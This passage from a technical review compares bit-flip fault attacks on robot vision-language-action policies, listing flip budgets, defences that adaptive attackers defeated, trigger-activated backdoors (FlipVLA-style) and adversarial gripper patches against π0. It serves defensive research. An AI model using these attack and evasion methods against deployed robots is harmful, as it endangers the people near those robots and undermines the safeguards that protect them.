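BitFlipScope, which Karamat and colleagues built for language models, looks for the damaged part of a model after a fault. If a clean copy is available, it runs both on the same inputs and finds the block of layers where their internal features begin to diverge. It then hashes the weight matrices in that block and compares only those whose hashes differ. Replacing the damaged matrix restored normal accuracy in every test.

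When there is no clean copy of the model to compare against, BitFlipScope slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how the model's error changes. A damaged block causes the largest changes, and BitFlipScope can then switch it off. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one flip reduced the score on a multiple-choice test from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the damaged block raised it to 51%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

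A robot with an intact model file can stop and reload it, which removes any persistent fault in the weights. Repair without a clean copy is less attractive, because a policy missing a whole block may make larger errors than a robot task allows. Karamat and colleagues used flips from an existing attack, not ones chosen to escape detection. An attacker might avoid detection by spreading smaller changes over many blocks.

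### Limits on commanded motion

A controller can refuse commands that exceed a set joint angle, speed or distance, whatever caused them. Gao and colleagues did not test such limits as a defence, and Horvath and colleagues used them to classify faulty plans rather than block them. Neither study therefore measured how well these limits protect a robot when its model's weights are corrupted.

Judging from existing measurements, limits on joint position and step size would catch SmolVLA's erratic plans, and a range check would probably have stopped OpenVLA quickly after 30 selected flips. But limits on arm motion would miss OpenVLA's reversed gripper command, and a small constant push in one direction could stay within every limit and still make the task fail.

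Motion limits are therefore likely to prevent more injuries than task failures. They should run on separate hardware, such as the motor controller. Horvath and colleagues likewise note that a language model's safety filter could have the same kind of fault as the model if both run on the same chip. A useful test would repeat the selected attacks with an attacker who knows the limits. It should count the dangerous movements that get through and the normal movements that the limits block.

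Only selective protection has faced an adapted attack on a robot policy in these studies:

| Defence | Tested on | Did the attacker adapt? | Robot policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding layer 1 | OpenVLA, closed loop | Yes, with a new search | Yes |
| Guarding the action head and layer 1 | Probably OpenVLA-OFT, recorded images | Yes, with a new search | Yes |
| Guarding 14% of the action expert | π0 | Yes, and the attack succeeded | Yes |
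| ECC | Graphics memory | Yes, GPUThor defeated it | No |
| Parity in the lowest bit | Vision transformers | No | No |
| RADAR checksums | Eight language models | Yes, with a new search and paired flips | No |
| Periodic hashing of all weights | No test | – | – |
| Duplicate computation against pulses | No test | – | – |
| *Rotated Robustness* | Eight language models | Yes, with a new search | No |
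| ObfusBFA | Five image classifiers | Partly, by flipping nearby bits | No |
| BitFlipScope | Two language models | No | No |
| Motion limits | No test | – | – |

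## Does the decoder explain the difference?

Gao and colleagues subtitled their paper "Action-Decoding Architecture Shapes the Vulnerability", and they suggest that a flow-matching decoder may weaken an error before it reaches the motors. But they write in an appendix that their tests of this idea do not isolate the decoder as the cause. The idea is plausible, but the weakening they measured is much smaller than the gap in flip budgets, and OpenVLA and π0 differ in many other ways.

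### The cases side by side

The table below includes results from Gao and colleagues for the INT8 VLAs, from Zhao and colleagues for the policies with a backdoor, from Horvath and colleagues for SmolVLA, and from Xie and colleagues for the Minecraft agent. The SmolVLA results come from simulated faults.

| Policy | Decoder | Parameters | Format | Place of fault | Kind of fault | Amount | Outcome |
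|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Token | 7 billion | INT8 | Early language-model layer | Persistent, selected | 3 flips | 0 of 50 attempts succeed |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 7 billion | INT8 | Early language-model layer, action head | Persistent, selected | 3 flips | Actions off by 103% of their usual size on recorded images |
| π0 | Flow matching | 3.3 billion | INT8 | Action expert | Persistent, selected | About 100 flips | 0 to 2 of 30 succeed |
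| π0.5, simulated | Flow matching | 3.3 billion | INT8 | Not listed | Persistent, selected | 300 flips | 0 of 30 succeed |
| π0.5, real arm | Flow matching | 3.3 billion | INT8 values | Output projection | Persistent, selected | 100 flips | 0 of 20 succeed |
| OpenVLA-OFT, backdoor | Regression | 7 billion | BF16 | Projector | Persistent, selected | 68 flips | 0% to 9.9% succeed with the trigger in view |
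| GR00T N1.7, backdoor | Flow matching | 3 billion | BF16 | Layers before the action transformer | Persistent, selected | 68 flips | 0% to 7.5% succeed with the trigger in view |
| SmolVLA | Flow matching | 450 million | FP16 | Expert weights, one denoising step | Transient, random | One 16-byte block | 0% of plans change by 100° or more |
| SmolVLA | Flow matching | 450 million | FP16 | Expert weights, all ten steps | Persistent, random | One 16-byte block | 20.4% of plans change by 100° or more |
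| Minecraft planner | Text tokens | 7.9 billion | INT8 | Arithmetic results | Transient, random | 2 in 100 million bits | Success drops sharply |
| Minecraft controller | Choice of one action | 61 million | INT8 | Arithmetic results | Transient, random | 1 in 10,000 bits | Success drops sharply |

No two rows in the table differ only in the decoder. OpenVLA and π0 come closest, because Gao and colleagues attacked both in INT8, on the same suite and with the same kind of search. π0 needed about 33 times as many flips as OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 also have different decoders from each other, but a budget of 68 flips was enough to ruin both.

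Models can differ greatly in fault resistance for reasons other than denoising. In the Minecraft agent, the planner fails at an error rate 5,000 times lower than the controller does, although neither model uses denoising. Xie and colleagues attribute much of that difference to outliers in the planner's features. A difference in features could also contribute to the gap between OpenVLA and π0, regardless of their decoders.

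### Denoising can repair a brief error

The best evidence for the decoder explanation comes from SmolVLA. A random block that appeared in only one denoising step usually caused a NaN or a small change, because later steps corrected most of the error. Errors in the last step remained.

The way these decoders learn explains the repair. Suppose only one action chunk, A*, is right for the current camera image. At time τ, a perfectly trained decoder with an unfinished chunk x computes the velocity

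v = (A* − x) / (1 − τ)

which points straight at A* from wherever x happens to be. In the last of ten steps τ is 0.9, so the finished chunk is

x + 0.1 · (A* − x) / 0.1 = A*

and any error from the first nine steps disappears. Real decoders correct less completely, because networks are imperfect and most tasks allow more than one good movement.

In *DRIFT*, Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed a similar repair in image diffusion models. They ran the models in INT8 and flipped random bits in the results of matrix multiplications, assuming the memory was free of errors. When they injected an error midway through the denoising, the affected pixel value jumped away from its normal course and then moved back towards it. Later steps often removed small errors completely, but larger ones could leave visible artefacts.

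This self-correction gave the models little tolerance on its own. Without protection, the image model DiT-XL-512 kept its quality only up to a bit error rate of about 10^−8, half the rate at which the Minecraft planner began to fail. The comparison is rough, because one study measured image quality and the other measured task completion. Wen and colleagues raised the limit to 10^−5 by using checksums to detect large errors and replacing each affected value with the one from an earlier denoising step. This works because the values change little between steps. Running the first two steps and a sensitive embedding layer at full voltage raised the limit further, to 3 × 10^−3, so most of the tolerance came from added protection. In chip simulations, the complete method saved an average of 36% of the energy across four combinations of model and test set.

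Wen and colleagues also found that errors in early steps did the most damage to images, whereas early errors were mostly corrected in SmolVLA. This difference probably comes from the tasks. A prompt such as "a dog on a beach" fits countless images, and the early steps settle the composition, so an early error can lead to a different picture. The team counted that as damage because they compared each image with the one the model produces without faults. A robot's camera images and instruction allow far fewer suitable movements, so later steps can return to nearly the same one.

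### A stored fault returns at every step

A flipped weight in the action expert distorts all ten denoising steps, including the last. If it adds the same error d to every velocity and nothing corrects it, the finished chunk is off by d. The perfect decoder described above would remove the errors from the first nine steps, but the last step would still add 0.1 · d. Perfect correction over ten steps therefore reduces a constant error only about tenfold, and real decoders reduce it less.

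In the SmolVLA simulations, persistent faults in the expert did far more harm than faults in one step. But the simulations compared these faults in only one flow-matching policy, so they cannot show whether that policy still has an advantage over a direct decoder.

Denoising also can't repair errors that arise before the decoder. It moves the chunk towards an action that fits the features the decoder receives, so if those features are wrong, it produces the wrong action. In GR00T's backdoor, the flips corrupt the features that enter the action transformer, and the policy fails despite repeated denoising. A flow-matching decoder therefore gives no reliable protection against faults placed before it. But the 68 flips were a fixed budget, not the minimum needed, so GR00T may still need more flips than OpenVLA-OFT.

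Gao and colleagues suggest that 4-bit rounding ruined π0 but not OpenVLA because small rounding errors build up over π0's denoising steps. If so, it is not obvious why large errors should fade over those steps, as the decoder explanation requires.

### The contraction bound

Gao and colleagues describe the possible protection mathematically. A denoising process contracts if two slightly different unfinished chunks end up closer together. Let s run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), let z be the error in the chunk, and let μ be the rate at which contraction shrinks that error. If a damaged weight adds a constant error d to the velocity, then in the simplest case

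dz/ds = −μz + d

and the error in the finished action is

z(1) = C · d, where C = (1 − e^−μ) / μ

Without contraction, μ is 0 and C is 1, so the whole error reaches the action. With μ = 1, about 63% of it does. Even strong contraction leaves some error, because error the fault adds near the end has little time to shrink.

From this Gao and colleagues derive a minimum flip budget:

K ≥ D / (L · b · C)

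Here D is the deviation the attacker wants, b is the most that one flip can change a weight, and L measures how strongly the most influential weights affect the velocity. If contraction halves C, the minimum doubles.

They did not measure μ, but one of their tests allows a rough estimate. They changed the starting noise slightly and divided the resulting change in the finished action by the change in the noise. Over three sizes of change, with 24 tests of each, the ratio was 0.16 to 0.38 for π0 and 0.04 to 0.22 for π0.5. If the error shrinks at a constant rate, this ratio equals e^−μ, which gives the following values:

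| Policy | Measured ratio | μ | C | Weakening of a persistent error (1/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, weakest contraction | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| π0, strongest contraction | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| π0.5, weakest contraction | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |
| π0.5, strongest contraction | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.30 | 3.4 times |

By this estimate, contraction weakens a persistent error by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0 needed about 33 times as many bit flips as OpenVLA, and π0.5 needed between 33 and 100 times as many.

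The estimate is only an illustration, because nobody has verified that the error shrinks at least at rate μ in every direction and throughout the denoising, as the bound requires. Gao and colleagues changed the noise in random directions and compared only the start with the end. An error could shrink in most directions and grow in a few, and a search for damaging flips would tend to find those few. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) analyses diffusion decoders, which are closely related to flow-matching ones. It finds that the learned part of the process can either shrink or enlarge an error locally, so ordinary training does not guarantee contraction. The paper proposes a training method to encourage it.

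The estimate may also understate the effect. Comparing 3.4 with 33 assumes that every flip does equal damage, but a search picks the most damaging flips first. In OpenVLA-OFT, the first three of 100 flips caused most of the deviation. If damage is similarly uneven across flips in π0, halving the effect of each flip could much more than double the number of flips an attacker needs.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps in π0, choosing new flips for each setting. With flips selected to increase the size of the actions, open-loop deviation fell from 0.057 with 2 or 5 steps to 0.025 with 20. With flips selected to push the actions in a fixed direction, task success collapsed at every setting, though this was measured on only 12 attempts. The smaller deviation is consistent with denoising protecting the policy, but Gao and colleagues do not treat it as a test of contraction,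 because extra steps only divide the same path more finely without changing what the network has learned.

### Similar errors in the actions, different results in the task

Three selected flips changed the actions of both policies by about 60% of their usual size, but only OpenVLA stopped working. The decoder therefore does not seem to protect π0 by weakening errors, since π0's actions should then have changed much less than OpenVLA's. Much of the difference in resistance seems to arise after the decoder has produced the actions, when the robot carries them out and receives new images.

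π0.5 fits this pattern too. Gao and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, each flip disturbs π0.5's actions more than π0's, even though π0.5 needs more flips before it fails.

The policies' inputs could explain part of the difference. π0 receives images from several cameras and the robot's joint angles, while OpenVLA receives a single image, so π0 may be better at detecting and correcting drift in the arm. π0's starting noise, which changes with every chunk, may also make the errors less consistent. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

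Average deviation is also a crude measure, because an arm can often recover from a small shift in position but not from a reversed gripper command.

### A parallel: image patches that fool π0

Researchers have already had to revise an earlier conclusion that flow-matching policies were robust to a different kind of attack. A benchmark of disturbed inputs had found π0 much more robust than token policies such as OpenVLA, but Tae and Lee (2026) call this robustness "largely illusory" in *DRIFT* (a separate paper from the image-generation study of the same name). They argue that earlier attacks failed because they did not account for how the decoder works.

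Tae and Lee's attack leaves the weights intact and places a small patterned patch on the gripper, in view of the wrist camera. The patch covers about 2% of the image and is designed to disturb the velocity in the first denoising step. The table shows how much each policy's number of successes fell, as a share of its normal successes, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. They ran 100 attempts per patch on each suite and repeated every attack with three random seeds.

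| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier attack on the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Earlier attack on the image features | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Attack on the first denoising step | 99.8% | 99.3% |

All the patches for π0.5 and the image-feature patch for π0 were twice as wide as the standard one. The attacks were simulated and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. A patch designed for one policy worked poorly on the other.

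The patch attack was weaker when it targeted more steps. Patches designed to disturb the first three or five steps removed only 77.5% and 79.7% of π0's successes, respectively. Tae and Lee found that the patch changes that most disturb early steps partly oppose those that most disturb late steps, so combining them cancels some of the effect. Gao and colleagues search for bit flips through all ten steps at once. It is unknown whether a search aimed at the first step would find flips that do more damage, and it may not. Tae and Lee point out that a backdoor from earlier work, which an attacker trains into the weights, needs a wide range of early steps to work.

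In another test, they showed π0 the patch during only one early step. The disturbance in the velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold, although the remaining steps used clean images. This growth seems inconsistent with steady contraction but does not rule it out, because near the end of denoising a decoder needs a larger velocity to correct the same error in the chunk. The velocities can therefore move further apart while the chunks move closer together.

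Much of the apparent robustness of flow-matching policies to bit flips and adversarial patches came from poorly chosen attacks. Gao and colleagues cut the number of flips needed to break π0 from about 1,000 to about 100 by changing what the search maximises, and Tae and Lee made a patch far more effective by changing its target. The patch resembles FlipVLA's backdoor more than a brief hardware fault, because in normal use it stays in view and corrupts the decoder's input at every step. Tae and Lee did not test their method on a token or regression policy, so their results show that flow-matching policies are easy to break, but not that they are as easy to break as OpenVLA.

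### What else differs between OpenVLA and π0

The two policies also have different language models, which could plausibly explain the gap, because OpenVLA's weakest layer is also a weak point in Llama 2 without any robot decoder. Zhao and colleagues disturbed single features at four depths of OpenVLA-OFT's language model and found that disturbances in the earlier layers caused the largest action errors. They used the same decoder throughout, so the location of a fault matters even when the decoder doesn't change.

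π0's separate action expert is easy to confuse with its denoising, because the two come together. The separation might make π0's vision-language backbone a poor target even if the expert produced its actions in one pass. Gao and colleagues themselves write that the location of the damaging bits does not explain why one decoder needs more flips than another.

Budgets also vary within each kind of decoder. They range from 1 to 10 flips for OpenVLA, depending on the version and task, and from about 100 to 300 for π0 and π0.5. This variation is smaller than the gap between the two groups, but each group contains only two or three related policies.

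Finally, every published budget is only an upper limit on the true minimum, as π0's drop from 1,000 flips to 100 shows. Better searches could lower π0's budget much further, but OpenVLA's budget of 3 can fall by 2 at most.

The search may also have worked less well on π0, because it ranks the bits only once, and that shortcut probably matters more for 100 flips than for 3. Gao and colleagues tried repeated ranking on OpenVLA but do not report trying it on π0.

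A fair test would change the decoder and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues used a comparable design for language models and the vision-language models built on them. Their results depended on how the bits were chosen, so a comparison of decoders should use several selection methods. It could use the policies Kim and colleagues have already trained, which put token, regression and diffusion decoders on OpenVLA's backbone. If the diffusion version needed far more flips than the other two, the decoder would be a likely cause. If all three failed after a few flips in the same early layer, the language model would be the better explanation for OpenVLA's weakness.
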